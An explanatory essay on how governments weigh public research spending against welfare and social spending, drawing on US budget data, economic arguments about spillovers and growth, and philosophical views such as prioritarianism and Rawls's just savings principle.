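# Public money for scientific research or for welfare: weighing long-run returns against present needs

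## What governments spend on research and welfare, and how the two are compared

Governments use the same taxes and borrowing to pay for scientific research and for pensions, health cover, food aid and other help for people in need. Every budget therefore contains a judgement, usually unstated, about how much of one to give up for the other. The two kinds of spending differ most in when their benefits arrive and who gets them. A food benefit reaches a known household this month, while a research grant may lead to nothing or, after twenty years, to a drug that millions of people take. Economists have done most of the measuring in the United States, so American figures dominate the evidence on both kinds of spending.

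### What counts as research

Statisticians divide research and development (R&D) by purpose. Basic research is done to understand how something works, such as how bacteria fend off viruses, with no particular use in view. Applied research is done to gain new knowledge for a practical end, such as whether the same bacterial defence could cut out a faulty human gene. Development turns existing knowledge into a product or process through prototypes, trials and testing. Public research spending means government money for any of this work, whether it takes place in a state laboratory, a university or a firm.

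The US federal government spent $179 billion on R&D in the fiscal year ending in September 2024. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Congress's budget office, breaks that total down by agency. Half, $89.9 billion, went to defence. More than half of the $88.9 billion for civil research went through the Department of Health and Human Services, mainly to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and accounted for $45 billion. The space agency NASA spent $11.4 billion, the Department of Energy $10.2 billion outside its nuclear weapons work, and the National Science Foundation, which supports university science across many fields, $6.9 billion.

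Much of the defence half of federal R&D money is not science in the ordinary sense. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, notes that about half of the federal total in 2022 went on development, most of it at the Department of Defense. So a comparison of science with welfare should probably start from the civil figure of $89 billion.

According to Campbell and colleagues, universities received 37 percent of the civil research money that federal agencies committed between 2010 and 2023. The agencies kept 27 percent for their own work, businesses received 15 percent, and 11 percent went to federally funded centres such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A little over half of civil research spending pays for people, and the rest pays for equipment, supplies and buildings. The total excludes tax breaks for research and the support that firms get from patents.

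Some estimates are lower. Clancy gives about $160 billion for 2022, and Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, puts the yearly total at nearly $150 billion. By any of these estimates, research has become a smaller share of federal spending. In 1964, at the height of the space race, it accounted for more than 10 percent of the federal budget, and the government spent over $2 on R&D for every $1 that private firms spent. By 2022, on Clancy's figures, research accounted for 2.6 percent, and the government spent 24 cents for every $1 that firms spent. Growth in private R&D has more than made up the difference in volume, but only 7 percent of private R&D is basic research, compared with about a third of government R&D.

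### What counts as social spending

Social spending covers public cash benefits, pensions, health cover, food aid, housing help and services for people in need. "Welfare" is the part aimed at people on low incomes, and in most rich countries it makes up well under half of the total. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, tracks total social spending in its *Social Expenditure Database (SOCX)*, which covers all 38 members. Our World in Data's *Data update* lists the database's categories, which include health, old age, incapacity, family benefits, unemployment, housing and programmes that help people into work.

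Welfare for children includes family allowances, school meals and health cover. Working-age adults receive unemployment pay, disability benefits, training and top-ups to low wages. Old people receive pensions and a large share of health care, and most of the money goes to them. In somewhat dated figures from the OECD (2020), pensions averaged 7.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and health 5.6 percent, out of total welfare spending of about 20 percent.

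The American programmes follow the same pattern. Social Security pays pensions to retired people, disabled workers and the survivors of workers who have died. Medicare provides health cover, mainly for people over 65. Both go to rich and poor alike. Medicaid, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, is welfare in the narrower sense, and so is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps. *The Food and Nutrition Assistance Landscape* (Hodges and Jones, 2026) reports that SNAP cost $101.7 billion in fiscal 2025 and helped 42.1 million people in an average month. All federal food programmes together, including school meals and a scheme for mothers and infants, cost $147.9 billion.

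### The two budgets side by side

The table compares these sums with the research budget, in billions of dollars. The 2024 figures for the three large programmes come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Treasury data that the Joint Economic Committee of Congress publishes.

| Federal spending, $ billion | Fiscal 2024 | Latest full year |
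|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 1,448 | 1,667 (2026) |
| Medicare | 870 | 1,073 (2026) |
| Medicaid | 618 | 723 (2026) |
| Food aid | 146 | 148 (2025) |
| Research and development | 179 | 179 (2024) |
| All federal spending | 6,735 | 7,396 (2026) |

In fiscal 2024 the four social items totaled about $3,080 billion, some 17 times the whole research budget and 35 times its civil part. Outlays on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid rose by $249 billion between 2024 and 2025, after the Congressional Budget Office's adjustment for payments that fell on weekends. That increase alone is more than the government spends on R&D in a year. Higher prices, more claimants and more expensive medical care drove most of it.

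If Congress moved 1 percent of spending on those four items to research, it would shift about $31 billion on the 2024 figures. Total federal R&D would rise by 17 percent, or civil research by 35 percent if all the money went there. Campbell and colleagues model a change of nearly this size, an extra $30 billion a year for civil research over ten years. By contrast, if the government stopped funding civil research and gave all the money to the same four items, they would grow by less than 3 percent.

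This imbalance appeals to advocates of research, but it can mislead. A 1 percent cut is small only if it falls evenly, and pensions are politically hard to touch. Taking the $31 billion from SNAP alone would cut the programme by about 30 percent, or about $730 a year for each recipient. A 1 percent cut confined to Medicaid and food aid, which mainly serve people on low incomes, would raise only $7.6 billion, enough to increase civil research spending by about 9 percent. People who argue about the trade-off do not always make clear whether they mean 1 percent of social spending or 1 percent of welfare, which are very different proposals.

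Public social spending varies widely among rich countries. In 2024 it was highest in Austria, Finland and France, at just over 30 percent of GDP, according to the OECD. Germany spent 27.9 percent and Japan 24.7 percent. The United States was a little below the OECD average, and South Korea was near the bottom of the list. The public figure understates what Americans spend on social purposes, because private health insurance and pensions are unusually large in the United States. Private social spending was between 11 and 13 percent of GDP in the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands in 2021, compared with an OECD average of about 3.5 percent.

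Countries rank differently on research spending than on welfare spending. In 2021, the latest year for which Clancy compares countries, government R&D was slightly more than 1.1 percent of GDP in South Korea, over 0.9 percent in Germany and about 0.7 percent in the United States. South Korea's high research spending and small welfare state fit the idea of a trade-off, but Germany spends a larger share of GDP than the United States on both. Three countries are too few to settle whether one kind of spending crowds out the other, but Germany shows that a government can be generous with both if it is willing to raise the money.

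### What a dollar costs and who gains from it

The opportunity cost of any spending is the value of the best other use of the same money. If $1 billion of research spending displaces food aid, roughly 410,000 people lose a year of it, at SNAP's average cost of about $2,400 a person. But the money might come from elsewhere. According to the Joint Economic Committee, the federal government spent $917 billion on defence and $1,052 billion on interest in fiscal 2026, and borrowed nearly $2 trillion. Extra research money might come from any of these budgets, from higher taxes or from future taxpayers, so the comparison with welfare depends on the assumption that welfare would otherwise have received the money.

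Much of the benefit of research spills over to people or firms that neither funded the work nor did it. If a project costs a firm $10 million and would earn it $8 million, while rivals and customers would gain another $20 million from the idea, the firm will turn it down, although society would come out $18 million ahead. The social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer. Where it far exceeds the private return, which is the payer's own gain, markets do too little research. Clancy adds that a government is better placed than a firm to pay for such work, because it recovers part of the spillover by taxing whoever profits. Some of the benefit also goes abroad, where the government that funded the work cannot tax it.

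Economists measure these gains across a whole economy using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Output is usually written as *Y = A × F(K, L)*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is TFP. If labour and capital together grow by 2 percent in a year and output grows by 3 percent, TFP has grown by about 1 percent. Campbell and colleagues treat research as an investment that adds to a stock of knowledge, which loses value over time as equipment does, and estimate how changes in that stock affect TFP and GDP. As a check, they also make a bottom-up estimate based on the number of researchers the money employs and trains. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital, so it includes the effect of anything that gets more from the same inputs, such as better management. It does not reflect longer lives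 unless they also raise output.

### The next dollar, and the dollar that comes late

Budget decisions almost always concern spending a bit more or a bit less on research or welfare, so the relevant figure is the marginal return (what the next dollar earns) rather than the average. Suppose an agency ranks its applications by promise and funds the best hundred, which together return $5 for every dollar. If application 101 would return $2 per dollar, the agency should use that $2 figure when deciding whether to enlarge the budget. The gap between the average and marginal returns depends on how well the agency can tell good proposals from bad ones. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), cited by Clancy, tried to measure it by comparing ordinary NIH projects with those funded by an unexpected budget increase after the 2008 financial crisis. The additional projects had between 7 and 43 percent worse publication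 results, depending on the measure.

An extra dollar of social spending may also do less good than the average dollar does now. In a food aid programme, for example, it could raise the benefit of a family already enrolled or admit a family with a slightly higher income. Both research and social spending should be judged against what would have happened without the money. Mohsin argues that studies of research funding rarely make this comparison rigorously, since a discovery that followed a grant might have come anyway.

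Timing is the last complication. Congress can vote research money today and wait years before agencies have even spent it: Campbell and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters goes out within two years and that the remainder can take up to seven. Discovery and use come later still, and Clancy regards a lag of about 20 years from basic science to technology as reasonable. To compare such distant gains with help today, economists convert them to present value, the sum that would be worth as much now. The formula is

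*present value = future sum ÷ (1 + r)^t*

where *t* is the number of years and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less. With inflation already taken out, $100 received in 30 years is worth about $55 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $41 at 3 percent and $13 at 7 percent. Read the other way round, $100 spent on research now must yield $181 in 30 years to break even at 2 percent, and $761 at 7 percent. The same project can therefore look excellent or hopeless before anyone disputes a single fact about the science, and economists do not agree on which rate is right.

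People take three broad positions on the trade-off. Some would move money towards research, because its social return looks high and private firms will not fund enough of it. Others would meet present needs first, because a dollar matters more to a poor person today than to someone later who will probably be richer. A third group thinks governments mostly don't have to choose, because they can fund both and some social spending is itself an investment. The three groups disagree about what an extra dollar earns in each use, how to compare gains to rich and poor, how much the future should count, how to treat uncertain returns, and how AI affects all of these.

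## The case for moving money towards research

In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, wrote to Ernst Stuhlinger, a NASA scientist studying a crewed voyage to Mars. She asked how he could suggest spending billions of dollars on it while children on Earth were starving. *Why Explore Space* (Stuhlinger, 1970) is his reply, in which he tells a story he described as "supposedly true".

About 400 years earlier, a German count who gave much of his income to the poor met a man who ground small lenses and mounted them in tubes. The count took him into the castle and paid him to improve his instruments. The townspeople, who were suffering from plague, complained that he was wasting money on a useless hobby. The count answered that he gave them as much as he could afford, but would also support this work because something would come of it. The man's work, together with similar work elsewhere,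 led to the microscope. Stuhlinger thought the count had relieved more suffering this way than he would have by giving the town everything he could spare.

The story also shows the difficulties with the argument. Nobody in the town gained anything. Plague had largely left western Europe before anyone knew its cause, and Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium only in 1894, about three centuries after the count's time. Other people were also grinding lenses, so the count's money may have brought the microscope forward by a few years or not at all.

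Stuhlinger also argued that money cut from the space budget would not go to hungry children. Space took 1.6 percent of federal spending, or about $30 a year from a taxpayer earning $10,000. If Congress cut that money, the government would not collect it unless another department had won approval for an increase. Stuhlinger added that he would gladly pay more tax to feed children. His argument is a fair answer to someone who wants to cut research to pay for food aid, but it applies equally to cutting food aid to pay for research.

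Stuhlinger also expected spaceflight to help the hungry directly. Satellites could survey crops, soil and drought, and he cited an estimate that even a modest system would add many billions of dollars to yearly harvests. He expected slower progress on getting the food to people who needed it, which he saw as a political problem. He estimated that about a thousand space innovations a year passed into everyday technology, and predicted, without giving a calculation, that the spin-offs from a Mars voyage would be worth many times its cost. However, a government that wants better heart monitors can pay for research on them directly. Stuhlinger answered that engineers often make more progress when a very hard goal forces them to invent, which may be true but is difficult to test.

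### Why an idea differs from a meal

The economic argument for research starts from a difference between ideas and most other things that money buys. Romer (1990) calls a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A meal is both, but a design or a chemical recipe is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it at once.

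Oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, sugar and salts for people with severe diarrhoea, is a good example of a research result that can be reused indefinitely. Each patient needs a new sachet, made to the same recipe. Mousa and Gilbert's *A Defense of Weird Research* traces the therapy to research on frog skin and reports that it has saved more than 70 million lives.

Feeding twice as many people through SNAP costs about twice as much, but a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. If the $1 billion that feeds 410,000 people for a year instead produced an idea worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans, the benefit would be $3.4 billion a year for as long as the idea stayed useful. The case for research therefore depends on whether the money would produce such an idea, and on whether $10 a year for every American outweighs a year's food for 410,000 poor people.

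### Why firms do too little research

The American economist Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why markets neglect basic science. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made a similar argument about invention in general, giving three reasons why firms do less research than is best for society.

Research is risky because nobody can know the results beforehand. A company can insure its factory against fire, but insurance against failed inventions would weaken its incentive to succeed. Large firms can spread the risk over many small projects, but this solves only part of the problem.

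Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Patents solve only part of this problem. If tests show that one metal resists heat, other inventors will try related metals, and Arrow thought that a patent system able to charge them all for the hint would be unworkably complex. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is as a starting point for more research.

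Arrow's remaining reason would hold even if patents were perfect. Sharing knowledge costs very little once it exists, so ideally everyone would use it free, but then the inventor would earn nothing. Suppose a part costs $10 to make and sells at that price. Buyers take 2 million of them, and would take another million for each dollar the price fell. An invention then cuts the cost to $2. The inventor earns most by charging manufacturers a royalty of $5 a part. The price falls to $7, sales rise to 5 million, and the inventor collects $25 million in royalties, while buyers gain $10.5 million. If manufacturers could use the invention free, the price would fall to $2 and the total gain would be $48 million. If the invention cost $30 million to develop, no firm would pay for it, because the royalties wouldn't cover the cost, even though society would gain $35.5 million at the $7 price.

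Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies should pay for research, and that they should keep adding money until the expected social benefit of the next dollar equals its benefit in other uses. Welfare is one of those uses, so even a complete market failure in research does not show that money should move from welfare to research. Arrow doubted that anyone could do this calculation well, and thought that governments might at best adjust research spending according to its past returns.

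The argument compares real markets with an ideal, but real governments are not ideal either. Arrow saw that paying researchers for their costs, whatever they produced, would invite waste. Nelson became less satisfied with the theory over time. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he stood by most of his early work but argued that market failure alone cannot explain public support for university science, and that an explanation must also consider how universities and scientific communities work.

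Terence Kealey's *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) goes much further, arguing that science would do better without government support. One version of this view is that public money "crowds out" private research by hiring talented people whom firms would have used better. Kealey points out that Britain and the United States were richer than France and Germany during the industrial revolutions, although the French and German governments spent more on basic science. Hanania, in *Government Science and the Prestige Economy*, is not persuaded, because British and American firms could use German discoveries. Hanania also doubts that someone who works long hours studying the early universe would work as hard on phone cameras.

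Kealey's comparison is weak evidence against research spillovers. If anything, it suggests that spillovers cross borders, which weakens the case for any one country to fund research. A more serious objection is that governments have followed Arrow's advice for decades, so combined public and private spending may no longer be too low, even if markets alone would do too little research. Whether it is still too low depends on marginal returns, which Clancy estimates at roughly $2 to $5 in economic growth for each extra public dollar.

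### Bush's promise of general benefit

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, made the political case to the president before economists had worked out this theory. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) described basic research as "scientific capital" from which new products, industries and jobs would come. He promised higher wages, shorter hours, more abundant crops and cures for disease. He also listed fields that private money would neglect, including public health, housing, agriculture and some medical research. His requests were small by later standards. For medical research, he asked for $5 million in the first year, rising to perhaps $20 million a year.

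Bush did not present research as a rival to social provision. He accepted that the country needed more doctors and hospitals, but argued that they could not be fully useful until people understood disease better. He also wrote that science was no panacea and could help only "as a member of a team".

The Cato Institute (2020), which favours small government, attributes Bush's argument to self-interest, saying he feared that peace would break up the large body of government-funded scientists he had recruited. That may be true, but it doesn't make his argument wrong. Pamuk (2018) objects more convincingly in *Justifying Public Funding for Science* that Bush had no evidence that scientists following their own curiosity would produce the jobs and cures he promised, because no country had funded basic research on such a scale. Pamuk adds that citizens do not all value research equally, which matters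 when funding it takes money from other services.

### Cowen's argument for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the most ambitious version of the case in his book *Stubborn Attachments*. He argues for economic growth in general, with research as one possible source of it. *The Case for the Longer Term*, his summary of the book, starts from the problem that most policies help some people and harm others, and philosophers disagree about how to add up the gains and losses. Cowen thinks we can avoid this problem when comparing a society with a much richer one, because life in the richer one is better for virtually everyone. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. If so, governments should aim for the highest growth they can sustain, since that leads to much greater wealth.

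Cowen's case for growth requires policy to respect basic human rights, and he counts leisure and a healthy environment as wealth, along with GDP. He accepts redistribution that helps growth, such as programmes against malnutrition. He opposes it where it damages growth, for example when benefits fall so quickly as poor people earn more that they gain little from working. He also gives nearly full weight to the wellbeing of future people. Otherwise, distant gains would count for much less.

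The argument's force comes from compounding. Over 70 years, an income of $60,000 would grow to about $240,000 at 2 percent a year and $338,000 at 2.5 percent, a difference of 41 percent. In the first year, the extra half-point adds only $300. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

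Joshua Kim, who describes himself as a progressive, accepted the arithmetic in a reply to Cowen but argued for sharing a little more now, because his grandchildren will be far richer than people today even at mediocre growth rates. Cowen replied that wise spending on education, Kim's main example, should raise growth. That narrows their disagreement but doesn't remove it, because some help for the poor will never pay for itself.

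Cowen's argument also does not by itself justify a larger research budget. He says economists know fairly well which policies harm growth but much less about which ones raise it, and his main advice for helping the distant future is to invest in good institutions. To extend his argument to research, one has to show that more research would keep growth permanently higher.

### A faster rate or a higher level

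Economists distinguish between a growth effect, which raises the yearly growth rate permanently, and a level effect, which lifts income above its old path by a percentage that eventually stops rising. Which of them research produces depends on whether new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

*growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)*

Here *A* is again productivity, *R* is the number of researchers, *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

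*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) presents a model in which growth depends on the amount of skilled labour, and markets put too little of that labour into research. The model corresponds to a *β* of zero in the equation above. Under that assumption, 25 percent more researchers would permanently raise productivity growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent.

Charles Jones, another growth economist, argued in 1995 that *β* is greater than zero. In that case, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth continues only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If *β* is 1 and the number of researchers is already growing by 2 percent a year, adding 25 percent more of them still raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent at first. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to 2 percent, leaving productivity permanently 25 percent above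 its old path.

The table follows income in the two cases, starting from 100 and assuming that income rises in step with productivity.

| Years from now | No extra researchers | 25% more, ideas no harder to find | 25% more, ideas harder to find (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 128 | 127 |
| 30 | 181 | 210 | 201 |
| 70 | 400 | 563 | 475 |
| 150 | 1,950 | 4,060 | 2,412 |

The two cases look much alike for the first 30 years, so they are hard to tell apart using a few decades of growth figures. After 150 years, the extra researchers have doubled income in one case and raised it by 24 percent in the other. Cowen's argument depends most on the long run, which is also where the choice of model matters most.

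Direct evidence on research favours Jones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated a *β* of about 3 for the whole American economy. At that value, 25 percent more researchers would eventually raise productivity by only about 8 percent. Mousa and Gilbert report that drug companies spend 15 times as much to bring a drug to market as they did in the 1970s. They suggest that bureaucracy may explain part of such declines in research productivity, in which case better-run science could reverse some of them.

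The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) argued instead that the return on adding to knowledge might rise over time, because each new idea can combine with all the existing ones. That remains possible in young fields, but it fits poorly with what Bloom and his colleagues found.

Research spending that raises the level of GDP without permanently raising its growth rate can still be worth a great deal. One percent of American GDP in 2022 was about $260 billion, more than the federal research budget. If ideas are getting harder to find, growth should slow in a country that holds its research effort constant, which is a reason to keep increasing that effort. But the gain from any single increase is then limited and does not compound indefinitely, so people can weigh it against the good that the money would do elsewhere.

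### From past progress to the next dollar

The case for research can also be made from history, without a growth model. American life expectancy rose from 49 to 65 in the four decades before Bush wrote, mostly because fewer infants and children died. Between 1900 and 1940 the population grew from 75 million to 130 million and ate better. New knowledge, such as insulin for diabetes and better ways to prevent infection, made much of this possible. Welfare spending in 1900 could not have bought insulin for a diabetic child, because nobody had discovered it.

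This is probably the strongest argument for research, but it supports less than it seems to. Knowledge helps only when someone applies it, and Bush gave some of the credit to doctors and public health agencies. South Korea, one of Cowen's examples, was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s, but most of the science it needed already existed in richer countries. The country grew at first largely by investing and learning to use that knowledge, and turned to frontier research later.

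Bush's figures also provide little evidence about the effects of public research budgets. Most of the gains in life expectancy came before the government paid for much medical research, and he called peacetime federal support for neglected fields "meager and intermittent". Colleges and universities spent just $31 million on research in 1940. His better evidence for public money is penicillin, which went from small laboratory batches to mass production unusually fast because the government coordinated and supported the work. But that was a wartime programme to develop a known drug, whereas he wanted Congress to fund free-ranging basic research.

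Lists of successes have a similar weakness, because they leave out the projects that led nowhere. Mousa and Gilbert describe an NIH-funded study in which researchers stroked isolated rat pups with a soft brush and found that they developed normally. It led to trials in which premature babies who received massages gained 47 percent more weight than those who did not. Few people would have predicted that from the grant proposal. But Mousa and Gilbert acknowledge that many projects will fail, and a government spending its next $1 billion on research would have to pay for the failures as well as the successes.

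Past progress is therefore a very good reason to keep funding research, but a much weaker one for taking the next $1 billion from people in need. Some advocates would not take it from the poorest anyway. Cowen wants governments to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, and Hanania wants fiscal conservatives to look for savings in Social Security instead. Hanania would also fund some sciences, such as cosmology and the study of ancient DNA, purely for the knowledge, even if the average voter preferred to spend the money on food stamps.

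## The case for meeting present needs first

On July 15, 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and 25 poor families met NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, near the Kennedy Space Center. Abernathy said that a fifth of the nation lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and that the money for space should go to them (NASA, 2023).

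Paine replied that if NASA could solve poverty "by not pushing the button to launch men to the Moon tomorrow", it would not push the button. He called spaceflight "child's play" compared with the problems that concerned Abernathy. The two men shook hands, and Abernathy prayed for the astronauts. According to Niiler, he said he was as proud as anyone of the achievement.

Paine was right about that launch. NASA had already spent most of the money, and cancelling the launch would have fed nobody. But his reply did not address the next year's budget. A cut to the space programme could be worthwhile even if it didn't end poverty, as long as the money did more good elsewhere.

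Maher (2018) writes in *Grounding the Space Race* that Abernathy had come to protest the country's priorities, not the launch itself. History News Network reports that he made three requests of NASA, one of which was that its technical staff work on hunger. So he did not oppose science, and part of his argument was about what publicly funded researchers should study.

Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* reports that the poverty rate in 1969 was 31.1 percent among black Americans and 9.5 percent among white Americans. It also reports that the crowd at a Harlem concert booed the news of the moon landing that day. Scott-Heron (1970), in *Whitey on the Moon*, contrasted the landing with one family's troubles. A rat bites the speaker's sister, the speaker can't pay the doctor, and the landlord raises the rent on a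 home with no hot water, toilets or lights. The speaker, whose whole pay cheque goes on taxes, asks, "How come there ain't no money here?"

Apollo cost $25.4 billion, or about $2 billion a year. Divided among the 24 million Americans who were poor in 1969, that yearly amount comes to just over $80 each. A family of four would have received about $330 a year, or 9 percent of the official poverty line. Paine was right that the money would not have ended poverty, but it would have paid many doctor's bills.

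In the summer of 1970, the Senate came within a few votes of cutting NASA's budget in favour of domestic spending, a trade that Stuhlinger thought unrealistic. He argued that year that money cut from space would never reach the hungry, but a single Senate bill funded both NASA and the housing department. Senators added $400 million for urban renewal, sewers and water projects, and William Fulbright then proposed taking $300 million from NASA to help balance the bill. He lost by 32 votes to 37. William Proxmire proposed cutting $136 million from NASA, which he said could subsidise at least 125,000 homes for people on low and moderate incomes. He lost by 34 to 39.

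### A dollar does more for a poor person

An extra $100 might let a poor family pay an overdue electricity bill, while a rich family might not notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each additional dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. The same reasoning applies across time, because future people will probably be much richer than people today. Cutting food aid now to make them richer still would benefit better-off people at the expense of the poor.

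This is a good reason to help poor people, but a weaker one for protecting social spending as a whole, since much of it goes to people who are not poor. Anyone who wants each dollar to do the most good would probably send much of the money overseas, where people at the World Bank's extreme poverty line live on $3 a day, less than half the average SNAP benefit.

Some people in 2096 will still be poor, and research may help them too. A cure is also no less valuable to someone who is rich. In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge's 16-year-old son died from an infected blister because no doctor had an antibiotic. The argument that future people will be richer therefore works best against research that would mainly make future consumers a little richer, and less well against medical research.

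### Claims that a larger total does not cancel

One can accept that research would produce the greater total benefit and still think the needs of the worst off come first. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family could move to a city where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even if the healthy child stood to gain more.

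In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Derek Parfit defended the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He preferred it to valuing equality for its own sake, because valuing equality this way implies that making everyone equally badly off would be an improvement in one respect. In *On giving priority to the worse off*, an unpublished manuscript from the same year, he distinguished the view from the point that a dollar benefits a poorer person more. On the Priority View, even if two people would gain the same amount of wellbeing, the gain to the worse-off person matters more.

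One simple way to model this is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Raising one person from 25 to 36 then counts for as much as raising another from 100 to 121, although the better-off person gains almost twice as much.

The Priority View does not always put the worse off first, however. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the number of people who benefit and the size of their gains also count. A vaccine that spared enough comfortable people a serious illness could therefore outweigh food for a smaller number of hungry people. *Intergenerational Justice* also warns that the view could require heavy sacrifices today, because so many people may live in the future that even small gains to each would add up. This problem does not arise if future people will be better off than most people now, so whether the Priority View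 favours the present depends partly on forecasts of future living standards.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that justice does not allow larger gains to many to outweigh "the sacrifices imposed on a few". That passage is mainly about basic liberties. For income and wealth, he proposed the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

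Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, illustrates Rawls's difference principle with two groups. One policy gives each group 3 units of income and wealth. Another gives the poorer group 4 and the richer group 6, and a high-growth policy gives them 5 and 12. The principle allows the unequal outcomes because the poorer group does better each time. But on Picchio's reading, it doesn't require a society to choose the fastest growth if its members would rather work less. Research that mostly enriches engineers and investors could therefore be just, provided the poorest also end up better off. That condition is much harder to meet if the money comes out of food aid.

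Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that people have a right to subsistence as basic as their right to physical safety, because they cannot enjoy any other right without it. He defined subsistence as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care (Nickel, *Poverty and rights*). Yonehara's *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (2021) reports that critics, including Thomas Pogge, deny that any right is basic in this sense. One difficulty is that someone who has enough to eat, but no guarantee of it, can still vote and speak freely.

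Even if Shue is right, the argument protects only a modest minimum, which includes a hungry child's meals but not a comfortable retiree's pension. It also doesn't show that the money must come from the research budget, since the government could raise taxes or cut other spending. And the preventive care in that minimum includes vaccines, which come from research.

### How much one generation must save

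Rawls saw that putting the poorest first creates a problem between generations. If each generation is richer than the last, saving for the future takes from the worse off to help the better off. But if nobody saves, a society cannot build up the wealth and institutions that protect its poorest members.

Rawls proposed the just savings principle, under which each generation saves part of what it produces until the country can securely maintain just institutions. Richer generations save a larger share than poorer ones. Once those institutions are secure, people must preserve what they have inherited, but they have no duty to make their descendants richer than they are. Rawls rejected the idea that a just society "must wait upon a high material standard of life". Cowen, by contrast, wants the highest growth a society can sustain.

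To find the right rate of saving, Rawls imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they belonged to. They had to choose one they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Picchio points out that this is a problem for the first generation, which saves but inherits nothing. In his example, every generation has an income of 2 if nobody saves. With saving, the first has 1, the next has 3 and all later ones have 5.

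People who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would refuse to save. Picchio argues that people would reasonably take the chance and save, because the first generation's sacrifice is bearable and the possible gain is large. But he thinks the same reasoning would lead them beyond Rawls's rule, to one that requires continual economic growth.

If Rawls is right, a rich and just country could stop increasing its research effort without wronging future people, though its citizens would be free to do more. But Rawls ranked just savings above the difference principle, so until a country has secured just institutions, even its poorest members have no claim to the money it must save. A country may also need research to preserve what it has. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a generation that stopped looking for new ones would leave its children with worse medicine than it inherited.

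### Science that some taxpayers do not want

The speaker in Scott-Heron's poem pays taxes for a Moon landing that does nothing for their family. Pamuk describes a proposal by Rawls for such cases. Rawls separated the spending that justice requires, which everyone must help fund, from optional public goods such as the arts and sciences. A special branch of government would propose each optional project along with a way of sharing its cost, and the project would go ahead only if everyone agreed.

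Suppose a telescope costs $300 million and is worth $500 million to people who love astronomy but nothing to anyone else. Under Rawls's scheme, the government could build it only if the astronomy lovers paid the whole bill. But each of them could save money by pretending not to care, so the government might never build it.

The political philosopher Brian Barry preferred to settle such questions by a fair democratic procedure, such as majority rule. A voter might subsidise other people's football stadium and get an opera house in return. Rawls later accepted democratic votes on these projects, but he still held that "fundamental justice must be achieved first", and that only then could voters devote large resources to "grand projects in art and science".

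Abernathy asked for much the same order. That order suits Apollo, which Congress supported largely for national prestige, but not all research. Pamuk argues that if the state has a duty to care for people with a rare disease, it may also have a duty to fund the search for a cure. Governments also need scientific knowledge to make good policy, and citizens need it to hold officials to account. Pamuk concedes that nobody can be sure which projects will succeed, or whether they will succeed in time. The argument is still a convincing reason not to treat all science as a luxury, though it supports medicine and climate research more strongly than cosmology.

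### Harm that later help cannot undo

Some help is worthless if it comes too late. A U.S. Senate resolution (1968) warned that federal food programmes were not reaching many people with poor diets, and that this might cause "lifetime impairment of children". When President Nixon proposed a larger food programme in May 1969, more than 440 counties still had no family food assistance.

A study in Guatemala provides unusually direct evidence that the timing of childhood nutrition matters. From 1969 to 1977, researchers gave a protein-rich drink to children in two villages and a sweet drink without protein to children in two others. John Hoddinott and colleagues (2008) followed up with the participants as adults and found that men who had received the protein-rich drink before the age of three earned about 46 percent more an hour than those who had received the other drink. Getting it only after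 that age made no clear difference. There was no such effect on women's wages, and four villages are a small sample. But the result fits the idea that better food later in childhood cannot fully make up for hunger in the first years of life.

Early death is the plainest case. A society that lets someone die of a treatable illness cannot compensate that person with faster growth.

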